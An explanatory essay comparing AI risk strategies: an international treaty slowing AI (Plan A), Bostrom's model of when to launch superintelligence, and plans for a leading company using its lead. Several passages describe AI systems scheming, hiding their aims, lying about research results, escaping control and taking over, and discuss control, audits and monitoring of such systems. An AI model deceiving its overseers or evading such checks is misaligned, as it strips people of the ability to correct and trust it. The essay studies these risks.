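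Some people who accept the danger still doubt that politicians would act. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that American politicians treat AI and China as unrelated subjects. The reader also thought AI 2040 had overlooked a simpler and more popular option, a government takeover of the AI companies. A president would have no reason to make a deal with China without believing that superintelligence was close and dangerous, and a president who believed that would be unlikely to leave it in private hands.

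AI 2040 gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably do not worry much today about losing control of AI and believe time is on their side. They might change their minds if they saw more accidents, or realised that the American advantage in chips would last. He guesses that the United States would be the more reluctant partner because it is ahead.

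He is hopeful mainly because governments can change direction quickly. He cites the Trump administration, which opposed almost all AI regulation and then ordered a halt to the release of a Claude model over fears that users could get around its safeguards. The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games. In quite a few of them, American and Chinese players agreed to shut everything down, though usually after an AI had escaped.

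About ten of the games began with the two countries already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. This is weak evidence, because the plan's designers ran the games and assumed the hardest step had already been taken. The games that failed are more informative. In roughly two, the players limited compute without making research public. They made little progress on alignment, a new administration removed the limits, and a misaligned AI took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

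The AI policy researcher Richard Ngo criticised the scenario for assuming that the United States cannot regulate AI until China does, even though much of the American public already wants regulation. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate AI first and then ask China to do the same. He suggests, among other things, making companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take up perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50%. He argues that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

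Starting at home would also help with the schedule. In the scenario, the deal begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which would make the deal too late.

### Mistakes that inspection cannot catch

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the countries carry out Plan A. He thinks the most likely cause is regulators approving a dangerous system. Publishing every experiment would not prevent this, because officials would still have to judge whether a company's safety argument is sound or whether a rival's odd result is a threat. They may trust the companies too much or be afraid to stop something profitable.

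Plan A is meant to put regulators in a better position than a race would. They would have more time to learn, and outside scientists and rival companies would argue publicly against unsafe proposals. Kokotajlo thinks the danger is greatest in the first years, before officials have gained experience. He sees no way to remove it from any plan that ends in superintelligence, and tells people who find it unacceptable to support a shutdown instead.

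Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A, thinks it settles too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues the opposite. This is fair about the pace of development, since Alexander says development would speed up or slow down as people learned more. But the plan would leave less room for trial and error in choosing a few powerful regulators whose mistakes might be irreversible.

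### Openness and dangerous algorithms

Total transparency could also spread the knowledge that the agreement is meant to contain. In a LessWrong comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that limits on large data centres would no longer help if they published it. Under the reader's proposal, which is nearly the reverse of Plan A, only researchers with security clearance could learn about advanced methods, passing them on would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories. The reader cited American secrecy about military radar as a precedent.

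Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, objected that if the officials in the laboratories learned of such an algorithm, both governments would have it, and each could run it without the other knowing. Keeping the algorithm from the public would therefore leave the agreement just as unstable.

Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules given enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Plan A is meant to slow the search for better algorithms, and most of the progress in the scenario comes from adding chips. The disagreement is partly about facts. Another reader claimed that about 90% of progress in algorithms works only at large scale, in which case a published method would be of little use to someone with a few computers. If a small group could make the decisive discovery,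 publication would be much more dangerous, and so would MIRI's decision to leave small computers unrestricted.

### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson objects that Plan A lets chips pile up. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then building large structures out of dry wood to study it. He thinks that if the agreement failed in the 2030s, the resulting intelligence explosion might be ten times faster than the one the agreement had prevented.

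Unused algorithms would accumulate as well. Companies could research new methods as long as they published them, and the Consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Davidson points out in the LessWrong version of his post that a country leaving the agreement could start using all the banned methods almost at once. Broad diffusion would also keep increasing the number of companies and countries with enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion.

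The plan relies on the threat of mutual destruction of compute to protect against this, but Davidson doubts that the threat would be believable. A country whose rival has broken an AI agreement still has its own data centres and would lose them if it destroyed the other side's, whereas a country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by striking back.

The threat would also weaken over time. For example, a government that valued its independence at 100 and its new data centres at 20 would be willing to sacrifice the data centres once it saw more than a 20% chance that its rival was about to dominate it. If the economy came to depend on AI so heavily that the data centres were worth 60, the government would wait until the chance passed 60%. Kokotajlo expects the losses from destroying data centres to keep rising, so the threat would be least believable in the late 2030s, when the AI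 systems were most capable.

He replies that destroying data centres should have serious consequences, because otherwise governments would do it over trade disputes. For smaller worries they could use tariffs and ordinary diplomacy. He concedes that a president who sincerely believed alignment was solved might go ahead, and that other countries might be too unsure to stop it. Everyone would then have to hope the president was right. He still prefers this to the present race, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

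Davidson would reverse the plan, restricting new data centres and letting algorithms improve. If that agreement failed, companies couldn't go much faster until they had built more chips, which takes time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement supports a similar version, "Plan A*", and thinks heavy limits on chips could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version very reasonable and says he would be happy with it, but he still prefers his own for three reasons. Governments can destroy a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm. New methods are more likely than extra chips to break the safety techniques that work on current models. Finally, safer AI may be less efficient, so developers may need the extra chips to run it. If a safe design needed ten times as much compute, a growing supply could provide it in a year or two.

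The choice depends on how the agreement is likely to end. The additional chips are useful and do no harm if it holds until researchers solve alignment, but they make the situation worse if it fails suddenly. AI 2040 predicts that treaties like this will decay, and governments may not use the means of destroying the chips, so Davidson's version looks safer unless governments can make the destruction automatic.

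### Plan S

The scenario includes sketches of four other choices a president might make. In three of them, the United States keeps racing. The fourth, Plan S ("shut it all down"), is close to MIRI's treaty, and its supporters hope to gain more than 25 years.

Kokotajlo says Plan S might be better than Plan A. It might also do more to prevent a dictatorship, because nobody would have an army of AI systems to command. He objects mainly that Plan S would not last, and that development would then resume at full speed. A secret project would also become more dangerous, since the rest of the world would have stopped developing AI. And people would go without the cures and wealth that expert-level AI might bring.

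Some supporters would use the extra decades to make people more intelligent, for example through genetic technology, and leave decisions about superintelligence to their wiser descendants. One of them suggested that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Kokotajlo replied that raising the whole population's intelligence that much would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even under a strict ban on AI. A smaller group of enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster.

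He would probably move towards Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep a stable agreement for decades. But he would want something faster than Plan A if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world.

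## Bostrom's case for moving fast and then pausing

During the delays that Plan A and MIRI's treaty call for, many people now alive would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how much danger those people should accept to have superintelligence sooner, and concludes that they should often accept a great deal. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the paper's abstract in February 2026 (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

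Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" stance, which here means counting only the interests of people alive now. An impersonal stance would also count everyone who might live later. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, along with what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether and when to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have an operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because somebody who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day, or 62 million a year.

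### The simplest model

Suppose first that the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people would live *L* more years on average. With it they would live *M* more years, but the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone immediately. Launching gives people (1 − *p*) × *M* years on average, which is more than *L* whenever

*p* < 1 − *L*/*M*

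Bostrom sets *L* at 40, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For *M*, he assumes that superintelligence cures ageing, so that everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, so launching would lengthen the average life even if it were very likely to kill everyone.

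This result depends on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good as life now.

The basic idea predates the paper. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists the point that a person-affecting view favours speed.

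### How long to wait for safer AI

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's second model assumes that this research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Meanwhile, one person in 40 dies each year of ordinary causes and misses the long life that a successful launch would have brought. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the safety gains outweigh these deaths. Rearranging the formula in Bostrom's appendix gives the level of risk at which people should stop waiting:

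(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year. With these numbers, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes more than nine years. The table gives the best delay for some of the paper's other cases.

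| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model reported the mistake in the paper's LessWrong discussion, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.

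In Bostrom's model, the best delay is short when safety research goes very fast, because a year or two is enough. It is also short when research goes very slowly, because people would die waiting for small improvements. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, for example, the best choice is to launch at once. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research makes slow but useful progress.

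The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of one in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. People have 40 years left on average, so most deaths are decades away. If the formula uses the actual death rate of about 0.75%, and risk falls by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is down to roughly 6%. A risk that starts at 20% would take about 11 years to fall that far. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the right wait is a little shorter, but still much nearer ten years than eight months. The correction is smaller in the later models, where people are also impatient for a better life.

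Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) presents an earlier, simpler model in which humanity weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger of other disasters while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noticed that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. If so, better safety techniques might not make the world safer, because someone could use them to justify launching earlier.

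### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their lives. The first is discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing, while dying soon is nearly as bad as it was without discounting. Discounting therefore favors waiting longer.

The second is quality of life. If life after the launch is twice as good, people have a reason to launch sooner. This effect levels off because once the future is attractive enough, people mainly want the best chance of reaching it. Making it a thousand times better instead of ten times better changes little. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, since impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

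The third is caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, which suggests they value ten extra years less if they already expect to live for hundreds. Bostrom uses a typical measure of this attitude from health economics and finds that it favors waiting somewhat longer in most cases.

| What the model includes | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 80%, falls 1% a year |
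|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Also 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Also life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Also caution | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Even cautious people would launch at levels of risk far higher than most governments would accept. The chance of catastrophe remaining at launch is about 21% in the middle column and 58% in the last.

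### Who has most reason to hurry

The best launch date varies from person to person. An 85-year-old may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 25-year-old probably will. Somebody who is poor or in constant pain also has less to lose and more to gain than somebody who is comfortable. Many economists and philosophers think society should give extra weight to the interests of the worst off. Bostrom argues that doing so favours an earlier launch, though he does not calculate how much earlier. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich ones, but they can still expect fewer remaining years on average.

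The view that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little would reverse this. The old would have little to gain from superintelligence, while the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence of how they would value their thousandth year.

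### Why the pause comes after AGI

In the models so far, safety research is equally productive at all times. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after someone builds AGI. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the final one will be like. Once they have it, they can test it in a closed environment, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with their research. Progress slows again once they have solved the easier problems.

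In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk of catastrophe falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year. Over those 16 months, it falls by nearly half. The rate then returns to 5% a year for five years and drops to 2% after that. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the period of fast progress, and the chance of catastrophe at launch is about 20%.

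Bostrom calculates that if people in the same scenario could bring AGI forward, they would do best to have it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but everyone would get the benefits five years sooner. If the risk started at 80% or more in this scenario, they would do best not to speed up at all.

If the danger is 50%, the advice to hurry depends on the size of the burst of progress, which Bostrom chose for illustration. The burst would be smaller if researchers found faults at that stage without knowing how to fix them, as Byrnes warned might happen.

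The pause itself might be dangerous, for example if other people used nearly finished systems to make weapons. Bostrom models this by doubling the death rate during the pause. If the risk starts at 20%, this shortens the best pause from about nine months to less than four.

In a further version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its remaining risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even such weak tests are useful, because people launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to base their decision on the results.

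### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than none. He lists more than a dozen ways this might happen, including these:

- The pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
- Development moves to less careful companies or less cooperative countries.
- Governments exempt military projects, which are more secretive and more interested in destructive uses.
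- Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI advances explosively when the pause ends, much as Davidson fears under Plan A.
- Governments build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, and keep it.
- A short pause turns into a permanent ban.

Bostrom prefers a voluntary pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but officials may keep it going for too long or push the work into the armed forces. A worldwide ban with good inspection would avoid some of these problems, but he thinks it is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

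Bostrom compares the people who would have to end a pause to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in later. The officials in charge would also tend to be fairly healthy and not very old, so they would always have personal reasons to wait. His model, at least in its basic form, would not recommend another delay every time someone ran it, because the level of risk at which people should launch stays the same from year to year. The danger is that officials would not follow the model and would keep delaying.

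### Killing most people so that a few can live longer

Bostrom writes in a footnote that *p* could also mean the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. One critic on LessWrong took this literally, arguing that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is worth taking for 1,400-year lives, then so is killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live that long. The average lifespan is the same in both cases. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the critic argued that the first is worse, since the survivors of the second could have children and rebuild.

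Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that the later models include more factors. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. Some people also care about equality of outcomes, which the second deal would destroy.

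The first reply is fair, but it does not solve the problem. As the critic pointed out, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching when the second model recommends still carries a 32% chance of killing everyone. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is also weaker than it looks, because somebody has to decide to launch a superintelligence. Equality is a reason to prefer a risk that everyone shares, but it does not show that the risk is worth taking.

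The model also assumes that everyone who survives gets the long life. Another reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. Others objected that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using an obedient superintelligence to enslave everyone else.

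### People the model leaves out

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks that counting only existing people predetermines the answer. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity might have died out long ago. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, adds that ordinary people alive today want things that a count of life-years misses, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end.

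Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole of ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a better, mixed view, and that studying the parts separately is useful. He suggested that people who want a later launch for their children's sake may also want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out. He also argued that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

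Habryka's argument is the stronger one here. The reader who found the misprint calculated the best delay if people were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. The calculation doesn't settle how much weight future generations deserve, but a small weight is enough to change the best delay. Someone with a mixed view of the kind he describes might therefore favor something closer to Plan A than to Bostrom's slogan.

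Other readers complained that the paper treats superintelligence as almost the only way to live much longer. Bostrom does consider a medical breakthrough that comes before superintelligence. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause would grow from about two years to 22 if people were fairly patient and death rates fell, as soon as AGI existed, to the level he expects from superintelligence. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He told readers that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Aguirre hopes his powerful tools will do much the same. If such AI does speed up progress, people would have less reason to hurry the last step to superintelligence.

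### Nobody has asked the patient

Patients can refuse heart surgery, but Kulveit objects that in Bostrom's comparison a planner decides whether and when to operate, regardless of what the patient wants. Another reader pointed out that a failed launch of superintelligence would kill everyone, including people who had opposed it, rather than one patient.

Bostrom replied that working out what would be good for a patient can help the patient choose, and that he was not saying who should choose for humanity. He expects the decision to come from a process that is neither fully legitimate nor morally ideal, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to try to influence it.

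This separates the two questions properly, but the paper's own findings make consent harder to set aside. If the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, any date exposes some people to a risk they would sensibly refuse. Many people also do not want to live for centuries. A gain for the average person does not justify imposing the risk on everyone without their consent, just as it would not justify a surgeon operating on a whole ward.

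### Whether anyone in a race could stop

One reader compared the plan to driving at full speed towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last moment. Bostrom admits that the leading company, if it can be identified, is only a few months ahead. That lead would cover the first four months of fast progress in his scenario, but perhaps not the following year, even leaving aside how a company could afford to stop. He suggests that a rival might join the pause if there were very clear evidence of danger. The United States and China might also temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

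The company would also need to know when to stop. Bostrom's model has a clear moment when AGI exists but nobody has launched it, though he says in a note that the real process would probably be more gradual. AI's share of the research at Anthropic has also grown gradually, so a pause after AGI might have to begin before everyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in his models long delays are best for some high risks. But companies in a race already have strong reasons to follow his advice to move fast, and they would lose their lead if they then paused. The faster everyone moves towards AGI, the smaller anyone's lead is likely to be.

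## Plans B, C and D: what a leading project does with its lead

Bostrom suggests that the leading company use up its lead by pausing for a few months after it builds AGI. What it could achieve depends on how long the pause lasts and who supports it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by political will, meaning how much governments and companies would give up to prevent AI systems from taking over.

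| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Slow AI development and invest heavily in safety |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead and use it for safety |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Spend the lead on alignment, then hand over quickly to AI |
| D | A small team in an unwilling company | Little or none | Get what safety research they can from limited compute |
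| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to build political will |

AI 2040's treaty is a detailed version of Plan A. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his figure for Plan D as about 45% and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt has since raised his Plan A figure to about 19%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore remove about 58% of the risk, compared with 84% on his earlier numbers.

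According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. That is a good result, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers.

### Karnofsky's careful company

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy imagined an AI company called Magma that expected to build transformative AI within a year. Magma had six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy such a system. Karnofsky used "action risk" for the risk that Magma's own AI would escape control if the company went ahead, and "inaction risk" for the risk that a less careful company would build something worse if Magma held back.

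Magma's solution was to make its AI safe enough to use, then use it to reduce the danger from everyone else. The AI could do alignment research for Magma to share with competitors, strengthen the world's defences against misaligned systems, or help governments detect and stop dangerous projects. Plan C has the same structure but allows less time.

In 2023 Karnofsky offered a "playbook" with four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies that succeed, and better information security. He preferred that word to "plan" because "plan" suggests that everyone fails unless several unlikely things happen. A big enough success in some of the four parts could help a great deal even if the others went badly.

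*We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes a similar point about Google's safety plan of April 2025, which depends on at least eight conditions. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%.

Karnofsky thought helping a careful company was the trickiest part of the playbook. A company can always argue that it must move fast now to stay relevant and do good later, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether its leaders will ever slow down. Plan C skips this problem by assuming that a responsible company is in the lead. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned a significant share of it, and he accepted that this might affect his views.

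### Plan C step by step

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, one of AI 2027's authors, have written a rough draft of what such a company should do. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises it. They assume that the company is one to 12 months ahead, and that its leaders would accept a costly pause but are still inclined to take large risks in order to win. The work has four phases:

1. Preparation. The models are too weak to threaten humanity directly. This phase lasts until AI speeds up the labour in AI research about threefold.
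2. Mitigation and elicitation. The models are now capable enough for scheming, or secretly working against their developers, to be a serious worry. They can also speed up safety research. The company guards against the danger and gets as much useful work from them as it can.
3. Pause. The company stops making its models more capable in general and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
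4. After the handoff. AI systems manage the rest of the intelligence explosion.

By default, the pause begins when the models could take over both AI research and safety research if they were aligned. Pausing later means faster, more capable AI does the safety work, and researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. Waiting that long makes sense only if the company can get that far without disaster. To do so, the company would rely on "control", the same kind of containment and monitoring as in AI 2040's Plan A.

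If control is likely to fail sooner, the company may have to stop sooner, though Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some extra risk early on to save more time for the end. A company with an unusually long lead could also pause twice. Poor security also affects when to slow down. If Chinese progress comes mostly from stolen American models, American companies that slow down also slow China, so they lose almost none of their lead in the early part of a slowdown.

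The company should not use up its whole lead, because rivals will still be racing after the handoff. Its AI systems might give the rivals an alignment method cheap enough that they would use it. If safe AI remained expensive, the systems would have to stay ahead, persuade governments to restrict the rivals, or sabotage them. The most extreme option the roadmap mentions is the company taking over the world. People worried about concentrated power could reasonably object that this replaces an AI takeover with a takeover by the company.

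Greenblatt and Larsen say that Plan C would arguably still most likely end in a takeover by misaligned AI. They recommend the plan only for a company that cannot get more time. Their view is more pessimistic than Greenblatt's 2025 scheme, in which even Plan D had a slightly better than even chance of avoiding a takeover.

### Why hand over, and how it could fail unseen

The handoff would leave AI systems to build their own successors and make the strategic decisions, mainly to save time. Once AI can do all of this work faster than people, human checking becomes the slowest step, and a company with a few months' lead does not have time to check everything.

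Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse than this. They think companies will make their models too capable too soon and keep people nominally in charge after those people can no longer follow what is happening. The AI systems would then gain control without anyone deciding they were ready. A deliberate handoff at least gives the company a chance to test them first.

The first systems could be imperfect, as long as they were aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all three respects. Greenblatt calls this being in a "basin of good deference". If they fell short, small faults could build up. For example, if each new generation had a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody corrected, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such fault after ten generations.

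People may not notice the first misaligned AI. In a podcast interview about Plan A (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo says that a misaligned AI may understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needs to. Researchers can usually learn from failures, but this kind becomes visible only when it is too late. Some safety research is also hard to check. If an AI proposes a new theory of alignment, people may not be able to tell whether it contains a deliberate flaw, and they would be relying on it to align the next AI.

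On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a routine for catching such problems. Researchers audit a model in several ways while building it. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until the model seems well aligned, or change plans if it keeps failing in the same way.

How much this helps depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose half the models a company trains are misaligned, and its audits catch 80% of those without ever rejecting a good one. Out of 100 models, 50 good ones and ten bad ones would pass, so the model the company accepts would have a one in six chance of being misaligned. If 90 of the 100 were misaligned, ten good ones and 18 bad ones would pass, and the chance would be 64%. Retraining also uses up some of the lead each time, and it could make matters worse by teaching models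 to pass the audit, much as Byrnes warned about training a system to deceive more skilfully.

AI 2027 describes a company whose AI lies about the results of research into how models work internally and trains its successor to serve the AI's own aims instead of human ones. Researchers discover the deception while there is still time to act, and the public is outraged. But the evidence of misalignment is not conclusive, and China is only months behind. In one ending, the company carries on and humanity dies out. In the other, it slows down and keeps control, though a few people then hold power permanently.

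Mowshowitz calls the slowdown a "hard reset" and a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. He thinks it was written to turn out well in order to show that success was possible in theory.

One option for a company that can't make its AI trustworthy is to stop improving its models, let its rivals overtake it, and give its safety research to whoever ends up making the handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self-immolation". Stopping would show governments that the company's fears were sincere, though its rivals might ignore the research. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would agree to it, but they can imagine people later seeing it as obviously right.

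Another possibility is to copy human minds onto computers, so that people could think as fast as AI and would not have to trust its judgement. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives and perhaps cost trillions of dollars. He considers it almost hopeless under Plan C.

### What a lead buys

A rough way to measure a lead is to multiply its length by how much AI speeds up safety research. If AI makes the research five times as fast, a six-month lead allows 30 months of work at today's rate, and a two-month lead allows ten. The table shows how quickly that amount can shrink.

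| Situation | Length of pause | Work done, at today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, all spent | 6 months | 30 months |
| Two-month lead, all spent | 2 months | 10 months |
| Six-month lead, one month kept for after the handoff | 5 months | 25 months |
| The same plan, but the lead is really three months | 3 months | 15 months |
| The same plan, but a rival steals the model after two months and catches up a month later | 3 months | 15 months |

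In the last two rows, the rival catches up while the company still has ten months of planned work to do and none of its lead left for after the handoff. The company would then have to hand over to AI systems it had not finished testing, or let a less careful rival go first.

The scenario AI 2027, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, includes a theft of this kind. The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and has defences against criminal gangs but not foreign intelligence services. China steals a model that makes research on algorithms three times as fast, and so gains the same speedup. China remains behind because it has only about 12% of the world's AI compute.

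A rival can also use its own AI to speed up, without stealing anything. If it needs six months to catch up at its present pace, it will need three once its AI doubles that pace. An estimate of the lead therefore goes out of date quickly, and companies have little reason to tell one another how fast they are moving.

The fivefold figure may also be too high, since AI probably won't speed up every part of the work equally. If half of the research still went at human speed and the other half went five times as fast, the whole would go only about 1.7 times as fast. A six-month lead would then yield 10 months of work instead of 30. The slow half might include both the conceptual questions that Byrnes worries about and long training runs that researchers have to repeat.

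Even 30 months may be far too little time. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year with AI's help, in which case Plan C mainly improves poor odds.

### More time under Plan B, less power under Plan D

At the same fivefold speed, Plan B's one to three years would allow five to 15 years of work. To get that time, the government would have to protect its own project from theft and hold back its rivals before it could slow its own companies and work towards a handoff. In AI 2040's version of Plan B, the government holds rivals back by sabotaging Chinese projects, which again raises the dangers of MAIM. A government willing to regulate its own companies but not to sabotage China would have roughly the resources of Plan C.

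*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project draw up detailed agendas for using automated research to improve safety as well as capabilities. The project would need these agendas early, because every month it spends deciding what to ask the AI shortens its lead.

Under Plan D, the company will not pause, so a lead does not help. The safety team has to choose a few measures that need few resources, get useful research out of the models with the compute it is allowed, and prepare for a handoff whose date it does not control. It may have to wait for more capable models before it can finish the basic work. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this a desperate situation.

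Measures that take little effort may still achieve a good deal. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Buck Shlegeris once thought that misalignment would require a brilliant new insight. He now thinks researchers know of about 40 fairly easy measures that would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to carry out. Anthropic has admitted that it accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning more than once, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. A small team could prevent mistakes like this without stopping the company's work.

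### Whether planning for low political will makes it more likely

Greenblatt concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on Plans C and D. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* objects that his scheme treats political will as fixed, although people could work to increase it. Its author runs a think tank that does this work and tells readers to allow for that. The post cites an estimate that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and suggests that there should be at least as many advocates as researchers. At least a third of the policymakers its author has met at international forums had not reached even the first stage of understanding the danger.

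Plans that assume little political will could also reduce it. A company might cite Plan C as a reason to race, since the plan works only if somebody responsible is ahead. Its leaders could promise to pause later and ask governments to leave them alone until then. If several companies did this, none would have much of a lead to use. Some companies did pause parts of their work in 2026, but that doesn't show they would give up first place.

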